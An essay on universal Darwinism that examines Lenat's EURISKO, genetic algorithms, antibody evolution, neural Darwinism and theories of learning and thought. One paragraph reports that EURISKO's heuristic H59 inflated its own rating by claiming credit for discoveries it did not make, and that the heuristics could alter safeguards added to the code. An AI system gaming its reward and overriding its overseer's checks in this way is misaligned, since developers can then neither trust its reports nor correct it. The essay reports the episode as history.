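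But Lenat's summary is a little too bleak. In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried various improvements. Their comparisons with machines that did no scoring indicated that grading individual instructions can help. Dividing a problem into parts and taking them in order of difficulty also helped. The experiment is also a doubtful test of evolution, because the learner worked on a single program and did not breed from successful ones. It gave credit to instructions one at a time, although an instruction useful in one program may be useless in another.

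Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh came closer to evolution in their 1966 book *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution*. They evolved finite automata, simple machines with a limited number of internal states. Each automaton read a symbol, moved to another state and output a prediction of the next symbol. Mutations added or removed states or changed the moves between them, and the best predictors became the parents of the next machines. Lenat reports that the automata got stuck at always predicting "1". His own earlier program, PW1, made the same error.

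### Local maxima and flat ground

Suppose an automaton must predict a sequence that repeats 1110. If it always predicts "1", it is right three times out of four. This is a local maximum, a solution that is better than anything close to it but worse than something further away. To be right every time, the automaton would have to count the 1s since the last 0 and predict "0" after the third. Adding a state that also predicts "1" doesn't improve its predictions, and adding one that predicts "0" before the counting works will usually make them worse. Selection therefore eliminates, or at best does not favour, the first steps towards the better automaton.

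Friedberg's addition task has a similar trap. A program that answers 1 whenever either input is 1 gets 0+0, 0+1 and 1+0 right but fails on 1+1. Fixing that case takes several new instructions working together, most of which would be useless alone.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought that false peaks were often the lesser problem. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), he argues that on really difficult problems it is hard to find any significant peak at all. He describes a "mesa phenomenon", in which a small change usually makes either no difference to performance or a very large one. The landscape is then mostly flat, with cliffs, and a searcher who takes small steps wanders without learning which way to go. This would explain why fresh random programs could do better than gradual improvement. On flat ground, changing one instruction at a time means testing nearly the same program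 over and over, while fresh programs come from all over the landscape.

Minsky's remedy was to look for a different "heuristic connection", or way of deciding which candidates count as neighbours, so that the neighbours of a good candidate would be good more often than by chance. Lenat instead kept the old neighbours and used knowledge to choose among them.

### Plausible generate and test

Lenat proposed to keep natural selection as the test but replace random mutation with a generator of plausible mutations. In his example, a mutation that enlarges babies' heads makes birth more dangerous unless the mother's pelvis is wider too. If each mutation occurs in one birth in a million, the two will occur together by chance in one birth in a trillion. A rule in the DNA pairing changes in skull size with matching changes in pelvis size would make the useful combination far more common.

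Lenat's draft *The PLAUSIBLE Mutation of DNA* (1978) suggests that such rules might be in introns, stretches inside a gene that the cell copies into RNA but cuts out before it makes the protein. Their purpose was then unknown. Lenat hypothesized that introns have no effect while the cell makes proteins, but that when it copies its DNA for reproduction, they allow certain complicated copying "errors" and prevent others. A rule's position would show which gene it applied to. Since the rules would be DNA too, they could also guide changes to one another.

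An animal's experiences aren't recorded in its DNA, so Lenat suggests another way for DNA to accumulate correct rules. Suppose a rule specifies a change to some gene. The offspring that get the change also get a marker beside the gene, recording that this kind of change is good. The others get no marker, or one recording that the change failed. Either marker could be false at this point, but if the changed offspring do better, they spread and carry their marker with them, while false markers die out with the organisms that contain them. The hypothesis isn't Lamarckian, because nothing an animal learns during its life has to enter its DNA. The earliest rules would have arisen by accident and spread because they worked better than purely random mutation.

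Several colleagues asked when the cell would follow these rules. Lenat replied in a further note, *A THIRD Idea* (1978), that it would follow them all the time, so an organism's DNA would keep evolving slowly throughout its life. He suggested that the same rules guide the growth of the embryo, and that ageing is the damage left by too many experiments with DNA. But in animals, changes to the DNA of most body cells are not passed to offspring, so experiments in those cells could not help the species evolve.

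Lenat's main biological argument was about speed. The draft states that the human brain grew by 500 grams in 500,000 years, or about 20,000 generations, and treats this as too fast for random mutation. But that is only a fortieth of a gram per generation. Healthy adults' brains commonly differ by more than 100 grams, so ordinary selection had plenty of variation to work on.

### What introns turned out to do

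Unlike many universal Darwinists, Lenat made predictions that biologists could check. He expected introns to have bracket-like markers at their ends showing how far each rule applied. Nearly all human introns do begin with the letters GT and end with AG, but these letters mark where the cell cuts the RNA. Some introns contain sequences that help control when a gene is active. After cutting out the introns, cells can also join the remaining pieces in different combinations to make several proteins from one gene. Geneticists have not found any introns containing rules that guide mutation.

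He also predicted that introns would become more common as organisms became more complex. This is roughly true, since yeast has few introns and mammals have many. But complex animals also tend to have small populations, in which selection is worse at removing slightly harmful DNA, so the pattern could arise even if introns store no knowledge. Total DNA is a poor guide to complexity, as an onion has about five times as much as a person.

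According to the draft, introns must have some vital use because natural selection is so severe. That premise is wrong. Nearly half of the human genome comes from transposable elements, which spread by copying themselves and need not help the organism, provided they don't harm it too much.

A more interesting piece of Lenat's evidence came from Robert Schimke's experiments at Stanford. Lenat had heard that cells in these experiments regained a lost adaptation faster than they had first acquired it. Their DNA had grown longer during the first adaptation and had not shrunk all the way back, and Lenat took the leftover DNA to be a new heuristic. Extra gene copies are probably the better explanation. Schimke is known for showing that cells become resistant to the drug methotrexate by accumulating extra copies of a gene, and cells that kept a few of them could adapt faster the next time without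 a heuristic.

Even if a rule of Lenat's kind arose, it would be hard for selection to preserve it. A rule about one gene helps only when that gene is about to change, which is rare, and random mutations would keep damaging the rule in the meantime.

### Do matching heads and pelvises need a stored rule?

Later evidence on Lenat's own example seems at first to support him. In 2015 Barbara Fischer and Philipp Mitteroecker reported that women with large heads tend to have birth canals whose shape makes it easier for a large-headed baby to pass. Head size runs in families, so these women are also the most likely to have large-headed babies.

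Ordinary selection can account for this without any instructions in the DNA about how to mutate. For most of human history, a mother with a narrow pelvis and a large-headed baby was more likely to die in childbirth or lose the child, so genes for large heads survived better in families that also had genes for suitable pelvises. Selection can also favour genes that affect both head and pelvis, just as Watson's shared growth signal keeps an animal's legs the same length.

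If DNA stored Lenat's rule, a child with a new mutation in a gene for head size should often have another in a separate gene for the pelvis, whereas under ordinary selection new mutations in the two genes should be independent. There is no evidence of such pairing. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat himself remarked that human DNA appears to lack this rule.

### How EURISKO changed its own heuristics

Lenat could test the idea in a computer, whether or not it held in biology. His earlier program AM had searched for mathematical concepts by altering existing ones, each written as a short piece of code in the programming language LISP. For example, the definition of a set of sets checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got the definition of a list of lists, also a sensible concept. Such edits took no account of meaning, but they often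 worked because short LISP expressions correspond closely to simple mathematical ideas. As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, AM's edits produced little of value.

Lenat then tried to have heuristics modify one another in the same way. A heuristic is a small program, with a condition under which it applies and an action to take. Many of these conditions and actions ran to over a page of code, and changing them nearly always made them useless. The remedy, which took years to find, was to divide each heuristic into dozens of small labelled parts. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, the old edits began to produce useful heuristics again. This is much closer to Minsky's remedy than to the one Lenat proposed for DNA, because the knowledge was now in how the program represented heuristics, and fairly crude changes had a good chance of working.

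In EURISKO, every heuristic has a rating called its Worth, from 0 to 1,000, that rises or falls with its results. Lenat follows one heuristic, H12, through a round of changes. H12 had often succeeded, so another heuristic proposed making it more general, and a third did this by replacing AND with OR in H12's condition for when it might be relevant. EURISKO considered the new version far more often, but it was useful no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing AND with OR in such a condition, and another forbade changing a condition's main connective at all. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded its results. The ban on replacing AND with OR survived, as did a variant of one of the others.

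EURISKO also simulated the evolution of animals. When an improved animal had changes in two traits, the program could make future mutations of one trait more likely to alter the other. A single offspring might then have thicker fur, more fat, a whiter coat and smaller ears. Lenat reports that the animals hardly evolved with random mutation and evolved rapidly with heuristics, though he gives no figures. The result shows that remembered correlations can speed up a search. It is weaker evidence about DNA, because EURISKO could directly compare the traits of successful and unsuccessful animals, which a genome cannot do.

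One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999, and Lenat could not see why. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture. Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics could alter any safeguard he added to the code, so he eventually created a small part of the program that they could not alter. Like a transposable element, H59 succeeded without contributing anything. It is also a counterexample, from Lenat's own program, to his argument that introns must be useful because selection has kept them.

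### The fleet that won a tournament

EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game, *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Each ship has about 50 adjustable features, and a fleet can contain up to 100 different ships. EURISKO won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

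Lenat gave EURISKO a starting fleet of twenty large ships, the rules of the game, and operators that changed the number, size and weapons of the ships. At first, it mutated the fleets at random. It simulated battles between old and new fleets, each taking 2 to 30 minutes, and looked for the differences that had decided them. It turned these differences into heuristics, such as a preference for smaller ships or more armour, and used them to limit later mutations. If several heuristics could explain a victory, it built fleets that followed one and broke the others, then simulated battles between them.

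The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about twenty ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5, and after a few more exchanges the enemy had none left. EURISKO found its strangest design by accident, when a tiny lifeboat in one simulation outlived the rest of its fleet because nothing could hit it. EURISKO then made a rule of including such a ship. The organisers later changed the rules, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet, partly because the general heuristic of choosing nearly, but not quite, the most extreme design still held.

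The program ran for about 1,300 hours in all. Every twelve hours or so, Lenat went through the results, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the victory and EURISKO about 40 percent, and thought neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he recognised the importance of some of them when the program had not, and caught errors that would have wasted a lot of time.

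It is hard to tell how much of this success came from guided mutation. Lenat argues that there were too many possible fleets for systematic or random sampling, which is surely right, but cumulative selection is neither of these. A run of the same length with the same battles and only random mutations would settle the question, but Lenat doesn't report one.

Lenat's account of the game also poses a problem for his thesis that search needs knowledge. The game's designers had concluded from a detailed mathematical analysis that about twenty huge ships were best. Most players agreed, and Lenat thought they were applying rules that hold in real life. EURISKO had no common sense about warfare and therefore few preconceptions, and Lenat says this helped it find loopholes in the rules. Knowledge had kept the human players close to a local maximum. EURISKO's heuristics were useful because they came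 from the game itself.

### The reply from genetic algorithms

While Lenat was concluding that random mutation was hopeless for programming, other researchers were finding better ways to use it. John Holland of the University of Michigan set out the theory of genetic algorithms in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975). A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random candidates, usually written as strings of symbols. It scores each one, copies the better ones more often, and makes new candidates by crossover, which joins part of one parent to part of another. It then adds a few random mutations. Unlike in Friedberg's machine, new candidates inherit from earlier ones.

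A population gives some protection against local maxima, because different members can explore different places. Crossover can also combine partial solutions that arose separately, which a single line of descent would have to find one after the other. Neither is guaranteed to work. If one mediocre type takes over the population, crossover has nothing new to combine.

*The Genesys System* had more success than Fogel, whose automata got stuck. It evolved automata, and separately neural networks, to steer a simulated ant along a crooked, broken trail. The first ants were random and had no built-in ability to follow trails, but after 100 to 200 generations a large fraction of the population was almost perfect. The computer had about 16,000 processors, far more power than anyone had in the 1960s, but the task also made gradual improvement easier. The trail became harder as it went on, so an ant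 could do slightly better by getting past one more turn or gap. An automaton that always predicts "1" has no such series of small improvements available.

The choice of representation can help as much as the choice of task. Cziko's chapter *Evolutionary Computing* uses a program by Dawkins to show the power of cumulative blind variation and selection. The program draws 14 offspring of a branching figure, each with random mutations, and a person picks the one to breed from next. Dawkins was astonished when the figures came to look like insects. The mutations were blind, but they altered the instructions for growing a symmetrical figure. Random changes to the individual dots on the screen would have produced a smudge.

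John Koza, also at Stanford, applied the method to programs in the late 1980s and gave it its standard form in *Genetic Programming* (1992). He represented a program as a tree, in which each branch is a complete expression, and made crossover swap whole branches, so the offspring will nearly always run, though it may be useless. Koza's group later evolved electronic circuits that matched designs people had patented, and engineers at NASA used a similar approach to evolve an oddly bent antenna that flew on a spacecraft in 2006. These results refute the claim that unguided mutation can't design anything useful.

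They do not show that it can write software in general. Genetic programming worked well on small, well-defined problems but never scaled to programs of ordinary size, in which a random change almost always breaks something. Lenat had found the same with EURISKO's own code. The more recent systems that do improve substantial programs use language models to generate plausible changes.

Lenat was therefore right that a search among complex designs needs something to make useful changes common, but he concluded too quickly that this has to be a set of rules about mutation. Holland's and Koza's successes depended on people choosing a suitable representation and a score that rewarded partial progress, but the mutations themselves could be blind. In organisms, Watson argues, selection itself can make useful changes more common by shaping development.

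### Whether selected heuristics are Darwinian

A universal Darwinist could accept all of Lenat's findings. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1982) calls heuristics "compiled hindsight", which is very close to Heylighen's claim that all foresight consists of the remembered results of earlier trials. He adds that heuristics work only where the world is fairly continuous and stable, so that what helped in one situation will help in a similar one. Heuristics in EURISKO also vary, resemble the ones they came from, and survive or disappear according to their results. On this view, Lenat kept variation and selection and added a second population, of rules, that evolves alongside the designs.

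After the altered H12 failed, however, EURISKO identified what had gone wrong and wrote only heuristics that would have prevented it, rather than generating them at random. Selection then acted on a few candidates that were already likely to be useful. In Price equation terms, part of the improvement came from selection and part from the change between the old heuristic and the new one. Lenat wrote that new heuristics arise through generalisation, specialisation and, surprisingly often, analogy. Each of these methods uses what already works in an existing heuristic.

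A universal Darwinist may reply that the heuristics used to write new ones must have come from earlier selection. EURISKO produced most of its heuristics about heuristics, more than 300 by 1982, while people added 25 by hand. But Lenat and his colleagues wrote the heuristics it started from, and during the fleet runs Lenat removed bad ones every morning. EURISKO's results don't show whether their knowledge came in turn from blind trials, which is a question about human thought.

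Some of the program's adaptive change came from directed revision, so the program is evidence against strong universal Darwinism. It fits the moderate view, as does Lenat's hypothesis about DNA, in which natural selection creates the rules that guide mutation and filters every mutation they produce.

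## Antibodies, brains and trained behaviour

A mouse can evolve better antibodies in under three weeks. Antibodies are proteins that stick to a virus, toxin or other foreign substance (an antigen), which blocks it or marks it for destruction. White blood cells called B cells make antibodies, and those that make better ones tend to leave more descendants. Several of the scientists who worked this out later asked whether brains learn the same way.

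### How B cells evolve

Each B cell assembles its own antibody genes by joining fragments from several sets in its DNA, more or less at random, and enzymes add random DNA letters at the joins. The cell then carries its antibody on its surface. A person has billions of B cells, so a few will usually bind to any new antigen, if only weakly.

Those few multiply, and some of their descendants form germinal centres, clusters of about 2,000 cells in the lymph nodes. In one part of a germinal centre the cells divide and their antibody genes mutate. They then move to another part, where they pick up antigen and show pieces of it to helper T cells. A cell whose antibody binds more strongly picks up more antigen and tends to get more help, which sends it back to divide and mutate again. Cells that get too little help die.

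The mutation rate is about one per 1,000 letters each time a cell divides. *Secondary mechanisms of diversification in the human antibody repertoire* puts this at about a million times the rate in other genes. The variable parts of the antibody genes total about 700 letters, so a daughter cell has 0.7 new mutations on average.

Most mutations that affect binding make it worse. In *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape*, DeWitt, Vora and colleagues (2026) tested nearly all of the 4,161 possible single changes to a mouse antibody that binds to a chicken protein. About 36 percent of the changes at least halved either its binding strength or the amount that reached the cell surface, and under 4 percent at least doubled its binding strength. They then followed 119 germinal centres in which every B cell started with this antibody. The typical cell improved in 117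 of them, and by day 20 the average gain was about tenfold.

When DeWitt and colleagues simulated the same family trees without selection for binding, the typical antibody's binding became about five times weaker. The transmission term in the Price equation was therefore negative, and selection more than made up for it. Selection was also noisy, since the cells that started the largest bursts of growth averaged only around the 65th percentile for binding strength. But a tenfold advantage in binding lets a lineage double relative to its competitors about once a day, and the effect accumulates over thousands of cells.

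Mutations occur regardless of whether they help, but some positions mutate much more often than others. To see where mutations fall without selection, the team used broken copies of the antibody genes, which mutate but make no working protein. The mutation rate at each position predicted which changes appeared in germinal centres much better than the changes' effect on binding did (rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.22). Of 64 helpful changes that each needed at least two neighbouring DNA letters to mutate, only one appeared in the 30 strong binders they examined. Mutation is generally faster in the loops that touch the antigen, where a change is most likely to affect binding, but for this antibody most such effects were harmful.

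B cells also vary how often they mutate. Sometimes the descendants of one cell take over a whole germinal centre within days, dividing many times with no test of their binding in between. At the usual rate, a daughter cell has about a two-thirds chance of inheriting the heavy-chain gene (one of the two antibody genes) unchanged, so after ten divisions only about 18 of 1,024 cells would still have the original. In *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting*, Pae, Schwan and colleagues (2025) found that about a third still had it. When they forced B cells to divide extra times, the rate fell from 0.67 mutations per daughter cell to 0.12. Mutation normally happens in a short resting phase, which rapidly dividing cells skip. As in starving bacteria, the cell's situation changes the rate of mutation without directing it, though here successful cells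 mutate less.

This process is Darwinian in every respect. B cells copy themselves, their mutations are blind, all the adaptation comes from selection, and each round builds on the last. However, the improved genes never reach the animal's eggs or sperm, so they die with the animal and its offspring start again from the inherited fragments.

### Why immunologists gave up the template theory

Around 1900 the German physician Paul Ehrlich proposed that cells already carry a receptor for every toxin they might meet. Karl Landsteiner and others then showed that animals can make antibodies to almost any synthetic chemical attached to a protein, including chemicals no animal had ever encountered. It seemed impossible for a body to have receptors ready for these. In 1930 Friedrich Breinl and Felix Haurowitz suggested that the cell builds the antibody using the antigen as a template. In Linus Pauling's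 1940 version, all antibodies begin as the same kind of protein chain, and each folds to fit the antigen.

Cziko's chapter *The Immune System* lists the problems that the Danish immunologist Niels Jerne found with the template theory in the 1950s. Antibodies soon outnumber the antigens that supposedly shape them, and they persist long after the antigen has gone. A second exposure produces a much faster response, although no templates should be left from the first. Antibodies made late in a response bind better than early ones, whereas a template should work equally well throughout.

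In 1955, Jerne proposed in *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation* that the blood contains small amounts of many different antibodies before any antigen arrives. The antigen binds to those that fit and carries them to cells, which make more of the same. Macfarlane Burnet, who had earlier argued that bacteria are resistant before they meet a virus, revised the idea in 1957. He suggested that each cell makes only one kind of antibody and that the antigen causes the cell to multiply. This gave the theory something that reproduces, since a cell, unlike a protein, can copy itself and pass on its genes.

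*The Quest for Antibodies and Other Acquired Immune Receptors* (De Lerma Barbaro, Balkhi and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Burnet's version, unlike the template theory, suggested many experiments. Gustav Nossal and Joshua Lederberg found in 1958 that single cells make only one kind of antibody, even in an animal exposed to two antigens. Gordon Ada and Pauline Byrt later used an intensely radioactive antigen to kill the cells that bound it. The remaining cells could no longer respond to that antigen, although under the template theory the antigen should have been able to instruct them.

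In *Recovery of Antigenic Specificity after Denaturation and Complete Reduction of Disulfides*, Haber (1964) tested whether an antibody needs the antigen to fold. Haber completely unfolded fragments of rabbit antibodies, broke the chemical bonds that hold them in shape, and let them refold with no antigen present. The fragments regained much of their ability to bind the antigen. The order of the amino acids, which the genes specify, must therefore determine what an antibody binds. Lederberg (1959) had proposed this in *Genes and Antibodies* when, as he admitted, the chemical evidence was far from decisive.

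That left Landsteiner's puzzle of how a limited number of genes could produce antibodies against unlimited antigens. Susumu Tonegawa solved it in 1976 by showing that B cells rearrange their antibody genes.

### From antibodies to learning

In his 1967 essay *Antibodies and Learning*, Jerne pointed out that biologists had first explained the adaptation of species, the resistance of bacteria and the production of antibodies by instruction, then replaced each explanation with selection. His examples also included enzymes that bacteria make only when there is a particular sugar to digest. He asked whether learning also works by selection, with experience picking out patterns that the brain already contains.

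These examples are less alike than they look. When a sugar switches on a bacterium's enzyme, nothing varies or multiplies, because the bacterium is using a gene it already had. "Selection" here means only that the information was there beforehand, which is a much weaker claim than Darwin's. CRISPR, which nobody knew about in 1967, is a counterexample even to this weaker claim, because its information comes from the virus. Jerne's history is a good reason to look for selection in the brain, but it can't show that selection happens there.

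The French neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux argued in the 1970s that a developing brain grows too many synapses, the connections between neurons, and that activity determines which of them survive. A similar process certainly happens where nerves meet muscles. In a newborn mouse, several neurons connect to each muscle fibre, and within about two weeks all but one have withdrawn. Changeux later extended the idea to perception and thought, proposing that the brain spontaneously produces short-lived patterns of activity, which he called pre-representations, and keeps those that match what the animal perceives.

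*On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden, 2025) groups synaptic pruning with the immune response as local forms of variation and selection. But pruning alone can only select among synapses that have already grown, so it is closer to Empedocles' single round of selection than to the evolution of B cells. Brains grow new synapses throughout life, but the new synapses do not descend from successful old ones.

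The most ambitious theory comes from *Neural Darwinism* (1987), a book by Gerald Edelman, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the structure of antibodies. The theory's units are groups of tightly connected neurons that mostly fire together. Development produces a great variety of groups, which respond differently to the same stimulus. Connections strengthen in groups that respond well and weaken in the others, so the better groups are more likely to respond next time. In a review article with the same title as the book, Edelman (1993) also emphasises "reentrant" signalling, the continual exchange of signals between groups in different parts of the brain.

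### Whether anything in Edelman's theory replicates

Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA and later turned to neuroscience, attacked the book in a 1989 review, "Neural Edelmanism". The Scientist's *University Briefs* reports that he also told an audience in San Diego that its claims about itself were misleading. Crick accepted that strengthening a synapse could count as selection, if the strength of the connection corresponds to the number of cells in an immune response. But he pointed out that almost every theory of neural networks would then be a theory of selection. He found no worthwhile analogy between natural selection and brain development. The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod replied that the analogy was close, since a neuronal group's chance of responding again corresponds to an organism's reproductive success.

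Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and Evolutionary Approaches to Brain Function*, argue that this dispute confused two meanings of "selection". Neuronal groups don't reproduce, so Edelman's theory isn't Darwinian in the usual biological sense, and neither is Changeux's. But the Price equation doesn't require reproduction. Price used the example of beakers of solutions of different strengths. If the beakers with stronger solutions end up with more liquid, the average concentration rises, though no beaker has produced another. Edelman's groups fit the equation in the same way. By Price's own account, tuning a radio fits it too, so fitting the equation doesn't show much.

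Suppose ten groups of neurons each hold a different possible solution to a problem. Without copying, strengthening the best one makes the brain more likely to use it but leaves the other nine unchanged. If the brain could copy the best one over the others with small changes, it could try nine variations at once and still have the original if they all failed. Fernando and colleagues argue that this is the most powerful way to search when good solutions are rare.

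### How neural patterns might copy themselves

*Evolvable Neuronal Paths* uses the biologist John Maynard Smith's definition of a unit of evolution as anything that multiplies, varies and has heredity. The neurobiologist William Calvin thought that patterns of brain activity could qualify. In Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, Calvin suggests that the pattern for a single idea involves at least a few hundred neurons in a small patch of cortex, and that it can spread by copying itself into neighbouring patches. In his example, when a person hesitates over a fruit bowl, the patterns for "apple" and "banana" compete for space until one has enough copies to make the person reach for that fruit. Calvin allows that such contests may be only an extra, since much thinking is routine.

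The copying depends on cortical neurons that send branches to a ring of cells around them. When two of these neurons fire in step, the cells where their rings cross receive both signals at once and tend to fire with them. *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* (2008) objects that this might copy the firing of the neurons but doesn't explain how the connections between them are copied. Without those connections, the new patch presumably couldn't keep producing the pattern by itself.

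The 2008 paper describes a model that copies the connections. It links each neuron in one layer to a counterpart in a second layer. If neuron A drives neuron B, then A's counterpart tends to fire just before B's. Many synapses grow stronger when the sending cell fires just before the receiving one, so the same connection forms in the second layer. Copying errors are easy to make, because if A drives B and B drives C, A may also appear to drive C directly. The model therefore includes a mechanism for correcting errors. With it, simulated networks could evolve.

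Later models copy activity instead. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* (Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues, 2017) describes a model in which each network stores several patterns. When a network receives an incomplete or unfamiliar pattern, it settles on a similar one it has stored, though sometimes it makes an error or blends two patterns. Other networks then store the best outputs, so a successful pattern can have varied descendants. In the model described in *Novelty and imitation within the brain* (2021), networks with better outputs train the others. The population kept improving even on problems with many local maxima. But real neurons are noisy, and above a certain level of noise the population lost what it had accumulated.

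These models answer the objection that copying in a brain would need a miraculous mechanism. They don't show that brains actually copy, and in 2015 *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* acknowledged that no experiment had verified it.

Calvin attributed the lack of evidence to brain imaging that was too coarse to show the copying in progress. That explanation has become less convincing. In 2025 the MICrONS project published recordings from about 75,000 neurons in roughly a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, and a map of the connections there. Nobody has yet reported patterns being copied from one patch of cortex to another.

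Recordings do show that patterns compete. Erin Rich and Joni Wallis reported in 2016 that while monkeys chose between two pictures, activity in a brain area involved in judging value switched back and forth between the patterns for the two options. The monkeys took longer to decide when the activity switched more. This resembles Calvin's apple and banana, except that the patterns took turns in the same population of neurons and did not spread by making copies.

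The closest evidence for Jerne's idea came from Tonegawa, who had moved from antibodies to neuroscience. In 2011 he and George Dragoi reported that neurons in a mouse's hippocampus, an area important for memory and navigation, fire in certain orders before the animal has seen a new track. Some of these sequences correspond to places along the track once the mouse runs it. If so, experience partly selects from sequences the brain already has. Another group looked for the effect in rats and did not find it, so the result remains disputed. Even if it is right, the selected sequences do not produce varied copies, so the process resembles the first response of B cells without the evolution that follows.

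### The Law of Effect

Psychologists had a selectionist theory of behaviour long before anyone could record from neurons. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever. A cat would claw and bite at everything until it happened to open the door. Over repeated trials it stopped making the useless movements and escaped faster. Thorndike's Law of Effect holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat an act in situations where it has brought satisfaction, as Drexler's flatworms do in their maze.

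Skinner made this part of a general theory in "Selection by Consequences" (1981). He argued that natural selection shapes species, reinforcement shapes the behaviour of individuals, and consequences for the group shape cultures. He thought that selection by past consequences replaces explanations based on a creator or a purpose in all three cases. Skinner's training methods also made selection cumulative. To teach a pigeon to turn in a circle, a trainer rewards any slight turn, then only larger ones, until the pigeon makes a full circle, which it might never have done by chance.

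The parallel with selection can be mathematically exact. In a learning rule that the economist John Cross published in 1973, a reward moves the probability of the rewarded act some way towards 1 and reduces the probabilities of all other acts in proportion. If p is the probability of an act, r is its average reward, R is the average reward over everything the animal does, and a sets the speed of learning, then on average:

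change in p = a × p × (r − R)

A type of organism spreads through a population in the same way, with p as its share and r as its fitness. Suppose a rat turns left half the time and finds food on 80 percent of left turns and 40 percent of right turns. R is then 0.6, and if a is 0.1, p for left turns rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or one percentage point per trial.

The equation still doesn't mean that one lever press is the parent of the next. It also shifts probability only among acts the animal already performs. If an act's probability p is zero, it stays at zero, so new acts have to come from somewhere else.

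In songbirds, one source of new variants is a brain area called LMAN, which makes a young zebra finch's song differ from one attempt to the next. When researchers silenced LMAN, the song became much more repetitive. Evren Tumer and Michael Brainard showed that adult finches can use such small differences. They played a burst of noise whenever a bird sang a certain syllable at the wrong pitch, and the bird shifted its pitch to avoid the noise. Aaron Andalman and Michale Fee then found that within a day LMAN was pushing the pitch in the better direction. The variation may have been blind at first, but what the bird had learned was soon influencing its next attempts.

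### Choosing without trying

Animals can also stop doing something before it has had any bad consequences. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave some of the rats pellets away from the lever and made them ill afterwards. When these rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, they pressed it less than the others did. Pressing had never been followed by illness, so the Law of Effect doesn't explain the difference. The rats seem to have known what the lever produced and no longer wanted it. Adams found that after much longer training, rats kept pressing despite the illness, as the Law of Effect would predict.

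Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik had reported a related result in 1930. Some of their rats explored a maze for ten days without finding food. Once the researchers put food at the end, these rats soon made as few errors as rats that had found food there every day. They had evidently learned the layout without a reward.

Dennett replied to this kind of objection in a 1975 essay, "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away". A psychologist who explains clever behaviour by a clever planner inside the head still has to explain the planner. The explanation must eventually reach a process that needs no intelligence, and Dennett argued that generate and test is such a process. An animal may have an "inner environment", a stand-in for the outside world where it tries candidate acts and then carries out only those that do well. The inner environment was itself selected, by natural selection or earlier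 learning. Dennett later called such animals Popperian creatures, after Popper's remark that foresight lets our hypotheses die in our stead.

There is some evidence of inner trials. Adam Johnson and David Redish reported in 2007 that when a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, activity in its hippocampus represents positions ahead of it, first along one arm and then along the other. The rat may well be comparing the options before it moves. But the maze supplies both options, so the rat doesn't need blind variation to generate them.

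Dennett's claim about where the models come from is harder to support. Tolman's rats could hardly have known the maze's layout before they saw it, and nothing suggests that they invented many wrong maps and discarded them. A rat's hippocampus forms a usable map of a new place within minutes. Some of the firing sequences may exist beforehand, if Dragoi and Tonegawa are right, but the place determines which location each part of the sequence represents. This is much more like the locksmith filing a key to match the marks than a B cell improving its antibody. Natural selection built the brain that makes the map, as Dennett says, but that supports only the moderate view of universal Darwinism.

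## Creative thought and scientific theories

Scientists can't explore a theory that nobody has thought of yet the way Tolman's rats could explore their maze, so it is harder to see how a correct new idea could start as anything but a guess. Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that people who go beyond what they know must do so blindly, because anyone who could pick the right path in advance would already have the knowledge.

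### Campbell's theory of thought

In Campbell's theory, something produces varied ideas, the thinker selects among them by a consistent standard, and memory keeps those that pass. People test these "thought trials" against their picture of the world instead of the world itself, as Dennett's Popperian creatures do. One of Campbell's main pieces of evidence was the mathematician Henri Poincaré's account of a sleepless night in which ideas "rose in clouds" and collided until pairs of them interlocked. By morning, Poincaré had shown that a new class of functions existed.

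Campbell set a strict standard for blindness, which the psychologist Simonton (2013) quotes in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*. The ideas must be "independent of the environmental conditions of the occasion of their occurrence", and a correct idea must be no more likely at one point in a series of trials than at another. Campbell added that a new trial must not use the direction of the previous trial's error to correct it. The farmer who follows a good harvest by trying a similar dose of fertiliser breaks this last condition.

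Much ordinary thinking seems to break all of them. A plumber looking for a leak, for example, starts near the damp patch. Campbell answered that such shortcuts contain knowledge that people or their ancestors originally gained through blind trials, and that a shortcut still includes blind trials at some level. Radar lets a ship find other ships without bumping into them, but only by sending pulses in every direction and registering the few that come back.

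Poincaré's testimony only partly supports this answer. He compared his ideas to atoms that his earlier conscious work had set moving, and said they were the ones from which he could reasonably expect a solution. The ideas may have combined blindly, but he had already used his knowledge of mathematics to choose them.

### Whether the theory can be tested

The claim that blind trials originally produced every shortcut is close to untestable. If a critic shows that a thinker used knowledge, a defender can say that the knowledge came from earlier trials. If the record shows that someone derived that knowledge, the defender can say the same about the method of derivation. The quadratic formula, for example, follows from completing the square. Perhaps somebody found that technique by trial and error, and no surviving record could rule this out. These replies end eventually, because everyone who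 derives anything has an evolved brain, but by then the claim is only the moderate view of universal Darwinism, which most critics accept.

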